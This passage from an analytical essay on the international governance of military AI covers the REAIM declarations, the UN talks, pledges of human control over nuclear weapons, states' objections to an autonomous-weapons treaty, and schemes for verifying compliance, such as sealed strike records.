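The drafters qualified nearly all of this. Governments share information "where consistent with national security", arrange visits "where feasible" and take steps to build confidence "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate". The text omits the nuclear clause from Seoul. RSIS found that it reflected two of the five core recommendations made by an independent commission that the first summit had set up. It left out a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts.

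Support for the A Coruña text still fell. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, says that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed up to its 20 principles on the day. RSIS counted 40 later in February. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, well short of the 61 in Seoul. The declaration is the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China has endorsed.

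| Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | 57 (other counts: more than 50, more than 60) | endorsed | endorsed |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 47 by the end of that month, later more than 50 | drafted it, has since suspended work | did not join |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | endorsed | declined |
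| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 on the day, later 45 | declined | declined |

One explanation for the loss of supporters is that the texts became more specific. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Delegates also mentioned tension between the United States and its European allies. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defense minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves when their adversaries do not.

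Specific wording cannot be the whole explanation, at least for the United States. The Political Declaration is about as concrete as the A Coruña text, and both call for legal reviews, testing, training, documentation that auditors can follow, and clear responsibility within the chain of command. The United States had urged other governments to accept most of these measures two years before it declined them in Spain. The measures new to the A Coruña text, such as visits and information-sharing, are voluntary and subject to national security, so they would hardly have constrained any state. The American refusal therefore reflects the current administration's view of such texts more than its view of these particular measures.

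After the summit, it was unclear whether there would be another. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said REAIM was at an "inflection point" (UNIDIR, 2026). In June, Kenya announced that it would host the fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027. It had hosted REAIM's African consultations in 2024 and 2025. According to Just Security, the United States is less supportive of REAIM than before but has not rejected it as it has rejected a UN role in governing AI.

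### Taking military AI to the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea have also brought the subject to the UN General Assembly. Their first resolution, in 2024, asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Bruun and colleagues note that only 31 states replied, while 73 had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons. Most governments evidently have less to say about military AI in general than about autonomous weapons. The second, resolution 80/58 of December 2025, had 66 further co-sponsors and convened three days of informal exchanges in Geneva.

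UN member states met to discuss military AI from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the meeting as the first of its kind under UN auspices. The proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants agreed on none of them, but largely agreed to keep talking. Most states wanted a permanent UN process, and many saw a working group open to every member state as its obvious form.

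The three largest military powers behaved differently. The United States stayed away, which fits its earlier argument that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty. Russia attended and submitted a paper. Its representative was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures", Klare writes, but Russia suggested that its preferred forum, the UN Disarmament Commission, could agree on practical guiding principles. Just Security suspects the suggestion was mischievous. An American objection had kept the commission from meeting formally earlier in the year, so Russia ran little risk of having to draft the principles it proposed. China, which had voted for resolution 80/58, supported a new process and criticized Washington for weak oversight of its AI companies.

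A universal forum would fix one defect of the REAIM summits, which exclude Russia. But the American absence suggests that the United States, which drafted the Political Declaration, would probably not take part.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

Three nuclear powers, the United States, the United Kingdom and France, have accepted one limit on military AI in fairly plain words. In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised to keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The Seoul Blueprint takes this phrase almost word for word from their paper.

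The word "informing" extends the 2022 promise beyond the launch decision itself. A president who decides whether to launch relies on people and machines that detect missiles, judge whether the warning is real and set out the options. Under the promise, people have to stay involved in at least the critical steps of that process. If software alone classified a radar signal as an attack and an official passed that conclusion to the president, a human would still make the decision, but the promise would arguably be broken.

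China accepted a shorter version when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* calls this the first time the two powers had agreed on the point, after months in which China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) judged the statement helpful. However, it does not cover AI that analyzes warning data, where errors might matter most.

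In the 2025 report summarizing states' views, the UN Secretary-General urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans would make any decision on nuclear use. That year, the General Assembly passed resolution 80/23 on the risks of combining AI and nuclear weapons, but according to RSIS every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

RSIS attributes such reluctance to nuclear-armed states not wanting anyone to set conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That cannot be quite right, because the United States, the United Kingdom and France had already accepted such a condition in 2022 and again in Seoul, and China had accepted one in Lima. They seem more willing to state the principle themselves than to let the Assembly, where states without nuclear weapons are a large majority, state it for them. Some may also have objected to other parts of the resolution. A vote against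 80/23 is therefore weak evidence that a government wants to hand nuclear decisions to machines.

### What Trump and Xi have added

The American and Chinese presidents have met several times since Lima. Their October 2025 meeting in South Korea was mainly about trade and produced no new commitment on military AI. After their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump said they had discussed guardrails against AI threats linked to biological weapons, cyber warfare and nuclear risks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Historic moment US President Donald Trump hails China visit*. But *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that neither government's official account explicitly mentioned technology issues. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that Chinese statements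 also did not confirm Trump's account of the talks on nuclear weapons.

At Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' written announcements, which match closely except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing writes "AI". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

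The announcements on the dialogue and the channel contain no promise about weapons. The title of Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026) quotes Beijing's account of the talks, in which Xi also proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

The broadest commitment has the weakest form. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, also quotes him saying that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", a narrower version that would leave smaller attacks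 unrestricted.

The Shenzhen understanding can be read generously as extending the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to all military force. But its word "involved" is weaker than Lima's "control", since an officer who glances at a list of targets and approves it is involved. The public also has only one side's oral description of the understanding, from a cabinet member responsible for finance. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

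Bessent gave the interview on the same Friday that delegates in Geneva argued through the night over whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The United States could praise a promise of human involvement in Shenzhen and oppose binding rules on the subject in Geneva without contradicting itself, because it can decide for itself what the promise means.

### Twelve states compared

Twelve states show how support for a treaty and support for non-binding texts combine in practice.

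| State | Position in the UN talks | A Coruña, 2026 | Political Declaration, 2023 | Joint statements on human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | wants to negotiate a treaty now | endorsed | joined | none |
| Pakistan | wants a ban | endorsed | did not join | none |
| Brazil | wants to negotiate a treaty now | did not endorse | did not join | none |
| Singapore | hopes for binding rules, warns against haste | endorsed | joined | none |
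| France | supports negotiations, legal form open | endorsed | joined | 2022 |
| Germany | supports negotiations, legal form open | endorsed | joined | none |
| Japan | wants rules that can win consensus | endorsed | joined | none |
| United Kingdom | wants a mandate with broad support, has not asked for a treaty | endorsed | joined | 2022 |
| India | wants to continue deliberating | did not endorse | did not join | none |
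| China | supports a ban so narrow that it covers almost nothing | declined | did not join | Lima 2024, Shenzhen 2026 |
| Russia | sees no need for new law | not invited | did not join | none |
| United States | prefers voluntary norms | declined | drafted it, has suspended work | 2022, Lima 2024, Shenzhen 2026 |

Many governments want a treaty and also endorse non-binding texts. Austria is the clearest case, and Pakistan, Norway and Switzerland do the same. Of the seven states that proposed negotiating a protocol in October 2026, four (Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama) had endorsed the A Coruña text. For them, a non-binding text is an interim measure or a way to address uses of AI that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover. Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand also want a treaty but are not on Spain's list of endorsers. France and Germany leave the legal form open, so they fit only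 loosely among the states that support both.

Fewer states accept only non-binding texts than the debate suggests. The United Kingdom comes closest, followed by Japan, although neither has ruled out a treaty in principle. The best evidence that such a group exists is the 2022 paper of principles and good practices from the United States and five allies. All five allies later endorsed the A Coruña text, but the United States did not.

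A final group of governments now accepts neither a treaty with real limits nor a new non-binding multilateral text. It includes Russia and the United States. India is in practice also a member, because it opposes starting negotiations and did not endorse the A Coruña text, although it has not permanently rejected either kind of instrument. Israel is close to this group, since it voted against both of the 2025 resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI and is not on Spain's list of endorsing states. China only partly fits this group, because it formally supports a ban and voted for the UN talks on military AI. It endorsed the vaguest of the REAIM texts and none of the later ones.

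The United States joined this group only recently. It endorsed the Seoul Blueprint in September 2024, but in February 2026 it declined to endorse a text that overlapped heavily with its own Declaration. Its lead in military AI did not disappear in those 17 months, and checking compliance did not become much harder, so neither factor can explain the change. Both may help explain why Washington opposed a treaty throughout.

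## The reasons governments give: existing law, unsettled definitions and fast change

Governments that resist a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that the law of armed conflict already covers them, that nobody has defined them well enough to regulate them, and that the technology changes too fast for a treaty. The United States also argues that autonomy can spare civilians and, since 2025, that UN rules on AI intrude on national sovereignty. Most of these arguments count against limits of any kind, though any of them could be a reason to put limits in a non-binding text instead of a treaty. The objection that nobody could check compliance raises separate, technical questions.

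### Is existing law enough?

All sides agree that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but opponents of a treaty argue that this law is already specific enough to tell a commander how to use such a weapon lawfully. If so, a treaty would only repeat existing law. It could even weaken that law, because a state outside the treaty might argue that anything the treaty spelled out had not been law before.

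Russia takes this position, as the United States has since the expert group began. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a working paper, called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. American officials stress that this law binds people, so a weapon does not have to determine whether a target is lawful. Their next paper on the subject, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), gave the example of a system that operators program to work only within geographic boundaries. The people who set the boundaries then make the legal judgment.

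The hardest question for this argument is whether the law already requires human control. Bruun and colleagues report that Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC say it does, implicitly. The United States says that control and judgment are useful guidance on how to comply, but that no existing rule requires them. In March 2026 American delegates refused the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy.

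Neither side wants a person to steer every weapon. In the expert group's final week, Singapore pointed out that an air defense system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. According to the automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC told the same meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. In its view, people must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects.

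Suppose an army sends a drone to spend six hours searching a town for armored vehicles. The streets are empty at launch, and the officer in charge reasonably expects few civilian casualties. Four hours later a crowd gathers around a parked vehicle, and the drone attacks the vehicle. On the American view, the main legal question is roughly whether the officer judged in good faith and took feasible precautions. On the ICRC's view, the officer may have broken the law by using a weapon whose effects nobody could limit once the streets filled.

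This disagreement is the best reply to the claim that existing law is enough. Governments that agree the law applies still disagree about whether it requires human control, so a commander can't simply look up the answer. The objectors aren't the only ones who hold the American reading. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* (Varella, 2025) reports that Britain and Australia told an online meeting in May 2025 that control is a means of complying with the law, not a requirement in itself, although both accept the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". A government that wants human control and shares this reading has a reason to want new law. Mexico came close to saying so, since it preferred agreeing on specific new rules to imposing a common understanding of the old ones. Austria's position is more awkward, because if the law already requires control, a treaty would mostly write down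 an existing duty, and its main benefit would be clarity.

States can write a duty into a treaty without conceding that existing law lacked it. Article 2 of the CCW already provides that nothing in the convention or its protocols detracts from other obligations under humanitarian law, and this would protect a new protocol from that inference.

States have also added to existing law before, as when the CCW's parties prohibited blinding lasers in 1995 even though weapons that cause unnecessary suffering had long been banned. The United States, Russia, China, Israel and India have all accepted that protocol, and the ICRC (2026) cites it as proof that states can prohibit a weapon before its use becomes widespread. But armies had much less use for blinding lasers than they have for autonomous weapons, so the precedent is better evidence that a ban on autonomous weapons is legally possible than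 that these governments would accept one now.

The existing-law argument is also a poor reason to prefer non-binding principles. If the law is clear, guidelines about it are as redundant as a treaty, and if it needs explaining, a treaty could explain it too. Some of the drafts at the November 2026 conference described a text that would mainly explain existing law.

### Can anyone define these weapons?

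A ban has to define the weapons it covers, and objectors say that a broad definition would include weapons armies have used for decades, while a narrow one would miss new ones. This was a reasonable worry in 2017, when states defined these weapons differently. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4* records that Norway's definition covered any system that could search for, identify and engage targets without human intervention. Britain's covered only machines that could understand "a high level of intent", which no weapon of the time could do. Russia expressed concern about the conflicting definitions.

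Supporters of adding "identify" to the definition of autonomous weapons want it partly to keep guided missiles out. One such missile is the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air weapon. A pilot chooses an enemy aircraft and fires, and the missile then uses its own radar to intercept it. But the United States' working paper *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) presents the AMRAAM as a weapon whose sensors identify the intended target and whose computers select and engage it. Under that description, the missile meets all three criteria, so adding "identify" would not exclude it.

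The AMRAAM differs in that a person has already chosen the aircraft it is to attack. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons classes homing missiles as semi-autonomous if their users take steps to make it likely that the missiles will find only targets an operator has selected.

Loitering munitions, circling attack drones like the Harpy, are harder to classify because often no person picks the individual target. The Harpy identifies its targets if that means recognizing an object that fits a stored description. If it means deciding what kind of object to attack, people did that before launch, and the Harpy would fall outside a definition that requires the weapon to identify targets.

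Delegates at the May 2025 meeting read "identify" in both ways. The United States said that loitering munitions can generally identify targets, and it wanted the word in the definition to exclude old contact mines, which explode when something touches them. Austria replied that adding the word would leave only one of the five loitering munitions in the chair's background paper counted as an autonomous weapon. The ICRC suggested that if states kept the word, they should tie it to the system's own search for an object that fits the target description, which would settle whether the definition covers the Harpy.

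The word "lethal" is also hard to apply to the Harpy, because the drone is meant to destroy a radar and whether anyone dies depends on who is nearby. The ICRC also proposed clarifying that weapons which only injure people or damage objects still count. According to Bruun and colleagues, this proposal received wide support, at first even from Israel and the United States.

Some weapons are hard to define. Most makers of loitering munitions say that an operator controls the release of force, but some hint that their systems could attack without one, according to a post on the ICRC's blog (2023) whose main example is the Turkish Kargu-2. A definition based on what a drone can do would always cover such a weapon, while one based on how soldiers use it would cover it only on some missions, and an inspector could hardly tell which.

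The claim that there is no agreed description of autonomous weapons is out of date, because the CCW expert group settled on a characterization in September 2026. The chair's text read "select and engage" in September 2025 (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* covers the dispute over this wording), and "identify" was back by January 2026 (Acheson 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). The Pentagon has used a definition without the word "identify" since 2012.

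### The two-tier approach

Supporters of a treaty also argue that the definition doesn't have to settle which weapons are illegal. It could be broad under the two-tier approach, because states would ban only some of the weapons it covered. Austria made this point in 2025.

How much the approach would add to existing law depends on what it prohibits. In the version with the most support, states would prohibit weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, which existing law already forbids. Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed also prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and all autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants to limit the area, duration and scale of attacks, ban their use where civilians are present, and require human supervisors who can intervene. It would also restrict their targets to objects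 that are military by nature, such as tanks, because a house that soldiers have occupied may be a civilian home again by the time the weapon strikes.

The ICRC's proposals would allow the AMRAAM even if the definition covered it, and would let armies keep the Harpy with restrictions. They would ban a Kargu-2 that targeted people on its own. Existing missiles and air defenses would therefore remain legal, which addresses the fear that a treaty would ban them. It doesn't address the objections of a government that wants to build anti-personnel drones, because a clearer definition would make the treaty worse for that government.

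Unsettled definitions give states some reason to prefer non-binding texts, as long as those texts stay general. The Political Declaration loosely describes autonomy as a system operating without further human intervention after activation, and a government that draws the line elsewhere doesn't risk a legal claim. But precise commitments need clear definitions even when they are voluntary. A voluntary promise to keep autonomous drones out of cities needs a definition of an autonomous drone as much as a treaty does.

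### Fast change and informal agreements

In its 2018 paper, the United States observed that people often apply technology in ways "wholly unlike previous applications". It also values the flexibility of non-binding texts. Together, these points suggest that if nobody can predict what autonomous weapons will look like in ten years, governments should write rules that they can change quickly.

Governments also choose informal agreements in other fields because they are flexible and avoid the delay of ratification. They may also prefer informal promises because these are less public and more ambiguous. Governments can use informal agreements even when the stakes are enormous, as when the United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with a deal that included a secret American promise to remove missiles from Turkey.

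Speed and flexibility are plausible reasons for the Political Declaration's non-binding form, since the United States launched it within nine months of its first public version and later set it aside. Low visibility is a poor explanation, because the Declaration and the REAIM texts were launched publicly and the organizers wanted as many endorsers as possible. The closest thing to a quiet deal is the Shenzhen understanding between Trump and Xi.

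Treaties are less rigid than the argument implies. The legal scholar Helfer compares insurance policies to treaties' flexibility provisions, which let a state revise or even renounce its commitments if the benefits are smaller than expected. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, can amend its annex of controlled chemicals without a new ratification. In 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, after one was used in an attack in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, and the change took effect about six months later. A protocol on autonomous weapons could put general duties in the main text and technical limits in a similar annex. Under the CCW's consensus rule, however, a single state might be able to block every update, so the drafters would need a different procedure for the annex.

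Non-binding texts don't always change quickly either. The expert group adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019 and has never revised them. Most of the delay comes from getting governments to agree, which takes time whether or not the result is binding. Fast change is also a reason to start early. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press after the November conference. The ICRC likewise expects the risks to be far harder to contain once armies have deployed these weapons widely.

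### Would autonomy spare civilians?

The 2018 American paper makes the humanitarian case. It describes ammunition that destroys itself if it misses, software that estimates the damage from a planned strike, and weapons that steer themselves to a target more accurately than a person could. It gives the example of the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Accurate weapons can also carry smaller warheads. The paper concludes that states should encourage such innovation rather than "stigmatize or ban" it.

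The examples support a narrower claim. A laser-guided bomb follows a beam that someone points at the target, so the bridge example is evidence for accuracy, not for letting a weapon choose what to attack. In the examples closest to real autonomy, the targets are objects, such as tanks or incoming rockets. The paper gives no example of a weapon that can tell a fighter from a civilian without help.

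Better targeting can also lead an army to attack more often. The Lieber Institute's article cites Lavender, an Israeli system that generated tens of thousands of potential human targets during the war in Gaza. Operators often spent only about twenty seconds on each before authorizing a strike, despite a reported error rate of 10 percent. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the strikes, but its use is a reason not to assume that an army will use more efficient targeting to spare civilians.

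A treaty also does not have to discourage precision. The American paper itself cites the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which the United States has not joined. That treaty exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition detects and engages a single target and can destroy and deactivate itself. A protocol on autonomous weapons could include similar exemptions for precise weapons. If autonomy spares civilians, that is a good argument against a total ban, but not a reason to prefer non-binding principles to a treaty.

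### Sovereignty

The sovereignty argument is newer and broader. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. The premise is that UN rules would move decisions from national governments to institutions they do not control.

Sovereignty is a weak objection to a treaty. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, and in 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that the right to enter into international engagements is an attribute of sovereignty. A better version of the objection is that a popular treaty puts informal pressure on governments that don't join, but a non-binding resolution creates that pressure too.

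So the sovereignty argument is more about the forum than about whether an agreement is binding. It fits the American absence from the UN meeting on military AI in June 2026, and it does not rule out making promises to China alone. It does much less to explain American opposition to a protocol under the CCW, where the United States has a veto.

### Objections to the form and objections to the limits

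The objections seem to go beyond the binding form, since that form was still open throughout the expert group's work. The December version of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) even listed steps that states "should" take in addition to their legal obligations, such as legal reviews and human judgment and control throughout a system's life. Russia and the United States still weakened the text. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report also dropped the references to the design and development of weapons, and it refers only to humanitarian law where earlier drafts covered international law as a whole. In November, Løvold reports, Russia was still objecting to the words "prohibitions and restrictions" after the other states had given up the guarantee of a binding result.

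The draft could still have become a protocol, so a government that feared a treaty had an innocent reason to weaken its wording. That might explain part of the American conduct, because the United States said it wanted voluntary norms instead, as Jurist reports. Russia asked only for more discussion, which suggests that it objects to the limits themselves.

The argument about fast change is the only public argument that favors a non-binding text over a treaty with the same content. It also best fits the earlier American record, from the principles of 2022 to the Political Declaration. But it cannot explain why the United States declined the A Coruña text in 2026, since that text was voluntary and could have been abandoned at any time.

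## Verification: what could be checked and what checking would reveal

The verification argument against a treaty on autonomous weapons starts from the claim that a treaty restrains its parties only if each can check that the others obey it. Autonomy depends on software, which a government can change as soon as an inspector has left. A treaty would therefore bind only the honest states, while the others could cheat with little risk.

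In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) found it striking that verification played no large part in the Geneva debate on a ban, unlike in earlier arms control talks. The plainest official statement that AI arms control can't be verified comes from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created. It called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", though it also wanted the government to look for technical ways to check future agreements.

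Altmann, a German physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, warns that governments have sometimes used claims that a treaty cannot be verified as a pretext for rejecting it. Verification was a major point of dispute before the US Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1999. The National Academies then studied the technical problems for the government and reported in 2002 and 2012. In the second report, they found that the ability to detect tests had improved a lot. The United States has still not ratified the treaty.

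### Two drones with the same hardware

Suppose a treaty requires a human to approve each strike, and an inspector examines two drones with the same airframe, camera, processor, radio and warhead. One sends video to an operator and fires only on the operator's command. The other fires when its software classifies an object as a tank with high enough confidence. The inspector can photograph, weigh and X-ray both drones without finding a difference, because they may differ only in a single setting in the control program.

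To establish whether a drone can ever fire without a human command, an inspector would have to read its program and confirm that the drone really runs it. Armies would be very unlikely to allow this, since an enemy could use the target-recognition code to learn how to fool it. Technicians could also upload a version with autonomous attack soon after the inspection, as Altmann points out, so nobody can realistically confirm in advance that such a drone could not attack on its own.

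Inspectors enforcing the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had to distinguish the Soviet SS-20, which was banned, from the SS-25, which was allowed and looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this case with AI, which lacks a physical measurement that experts on both sides would accept. Research on the inner workings of neural networks has not yet produced evidence of that kind.

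The word "approves" is also ambiguous. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) asked whether an operator must move a cursor over the target, or whether saying "go" is enough when the machine presents a single group of targets. An inspector who watched an operator press a button before every shot would know that a human took part, but not whether the human had decided anything.

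A broader ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and missile mounting points. But around 40 countries already have armed drones, and Altmann thinks they will not give them up any time soon. Limits narrow enough for armies to accept depend on software, which is harder to inspect.

Gubrud and Altmann argue that a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing under autonomous control, and that a government would struggle to hide large-scale tests. That may be true of swarms designed to destroy tanks or ships, but a small test is easier to hide. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a reported test from around mid-2024 in which ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without human input. The public learned of it only about two years later. The report may also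 be wrong. The blog geopolemic points out in *Autonomous Lethal Drones* that it rests on one source and that the drones sent back no data or video that could confirm it.

### How much checking is enough

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse unlimited inspections because a team that searches a base for banned weapons also learns how the base works and how to attack it. In its account, fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why states seldom agree to limit weapons. A state could in principle let inspectors go anywhere at any time, and cheating would then come to light at once.

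Checks on compliance with an agreement must reveal enough that cheating isn't worth the risk, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. They must not reveal so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement. If no level of access meets both requirements, the two sides can't reach an agreement, even when both would be better off with one.

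A simple example with invented numbers shows how inspections can deter cheating without catching every cheater. Suppose that, compared with complying, undetected cheating gains a state 10 and detected cheating loses it 30. If inspectors detect cheating with probability *p*, a cheater can expect 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p*, which is 10 − 40*p*. This falls to zero when *p* is 0.25, so catching one cheater in four is enough to remove the expected gain from cheating.

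Suppose the agreement is worth 8 to the inspected state, and access that detects cheating with probability *x* exposes secrets it values at 40*x*. Its net gain is 8 − 40*x*, so it will not accept an *x* above 0.2. The other side needs at least 0.25, so no deal is possible. If a better method reduces the loss to 20*x*, the state can accept anything up to 0.4, and any *x* from 0.25 to 0.4 works.

Besides better inspection, a smaller gain from cheating or a larger penalty for it can make a deal possible, because either one lowers the amount of detection the other side needs.

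| Case | Detection needed | Detection the inspected state can accept | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.25 | 0.20 | no |
| Exposed secrets cost 20*x* instead of 40*x* | 0.25 | 0.40 | yes |
| Undetected cheating gains 5 instead of 10 | about 0.14 | 0.20 | yes |
| Detected cheating loses 70 instead of 30 | about 0.13 | 0.20 | yes |

(Coe and Vaynman's own model is richer. In it, the danger of openness is that the monitoring state may attack or build up its own forces once it knows enough.)

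The great powers limited battleships between the world wars without any inspections, because spies and newspapers could watch a hull being built in an open shipyard for years. They failed to limit aircraft and armies. Factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to military ones, so France insisted on inspections. Britain opposed them because they would have shown how far its stocks had run down.

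In the 1990s Iraq blocked inspectors from Saddam Hussein's palaces and from the office that both hid weapons programs and guarded Saddam. Its fear of spying was reasonable, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Many American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996.

During the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided it could not accept Soviet inspections of its own plants on those terms. The eventual treaty allowed permanent monitoring of one production facility, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

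Coe and Vaynman chose these cases for variety, so they cannot show how often secrecy is the deciding obstacle. But officials in these cases did weigh secrecy, and often said so. The arms races involved account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

### Where drones and AI fall

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates 24 weapon technologies on two qualities to find where the trade-off between verification and secrecy is worst. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and it determines how much checking a limit needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else an inspector would see.

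Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. But reactors and enrichment plants stand apart from the rest of a country's forces, so most states could let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency without exposing much else. Navies, by contrast, use warships for almost everything, but warships are easy to recognize, so the naval treaties did not need inspections.

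Arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to distinguish and the technology is widely integrated, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". They include cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. They find only one arms control agreement among these technologies, the Biological Weapons Convention, and consider it flawed because of verification problems.

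Limits on a technology can become harder to verify as its uses multiply, as happened in space. In 1967 the United States could accept a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit because it expected its own intelligence services to spot a violation. By the late 1970s satellites and spacecraft had many more uses, and a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the inspections needed to try might expose too much sensitive information.

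Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit military AI to fail because any sign of military use would lie deep in the code, and because governments would fear that access to one system could expose others.

Their framework doesn't quite fit a rule on human approval, because inspectors would have to tell one weapon from another rather than a weapon from a civilian product. That makes detection even harder, since the two drones at the base can be identical in every part. Inspection could also expose information about other weapons, since armies may use the same recognition software in many of them. Their pessimism about inspecting autonomous weapons therefore seems justified. However, the pattern behind it rests on only five technologies, and motor vehicles may lack limits because few governments would have wanted any.

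Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behavior rather than possession. Observers would then have to judge what a weapon did, which they can often see, rather than what it could do. But they would discover a violation only after the damage was done.

### Checking strikes afterwards

A rule that a human must approve each strike concerns behavior, and Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way to check compliance with it. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers that supports a ban on autonomous weapons. Their proposal requires armies to keep sealed records of each strike by a remotely operated weapon and later show some of them to an international organization.

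When an operator orders a strike, the control station saves the video on the screen, a view of the operator's hands, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. The army keeps this record. The station also calculates a hash of the record, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one bit of the record and that nobody can use to reconstruct it. The station stores the hash and the time in a "glass box", named for its public design, and sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fired. If the order came before the shot and the weapon holds the hash from that station, the station and the weapon were in contact at the time.

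The international organization collects the codes at regular inspections. Months later, when the information would no longer help an enemy, it asks for the full records of some strikes, chosen at random or because something looked suspicious. It recalculates the hash of each record, and if the result does not match the stored code, someone has changed the record.

The scheme is attractive because it would detect violations while exposing fewer secrets. The organization would hold only meaningless strings of characters until it asked for a record, and nobody would need to read the drone's software. It also wouldn't have to check every record. If 1 percent of an army's recorded strikes broke the rule, and the records showed it, checking 30 strikes at random would find at least one violation with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent, just above the 25 percent that the example requires.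 Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, rely on the same logic, in which checks need to make cheating a bad risk but don't need to catch every case.

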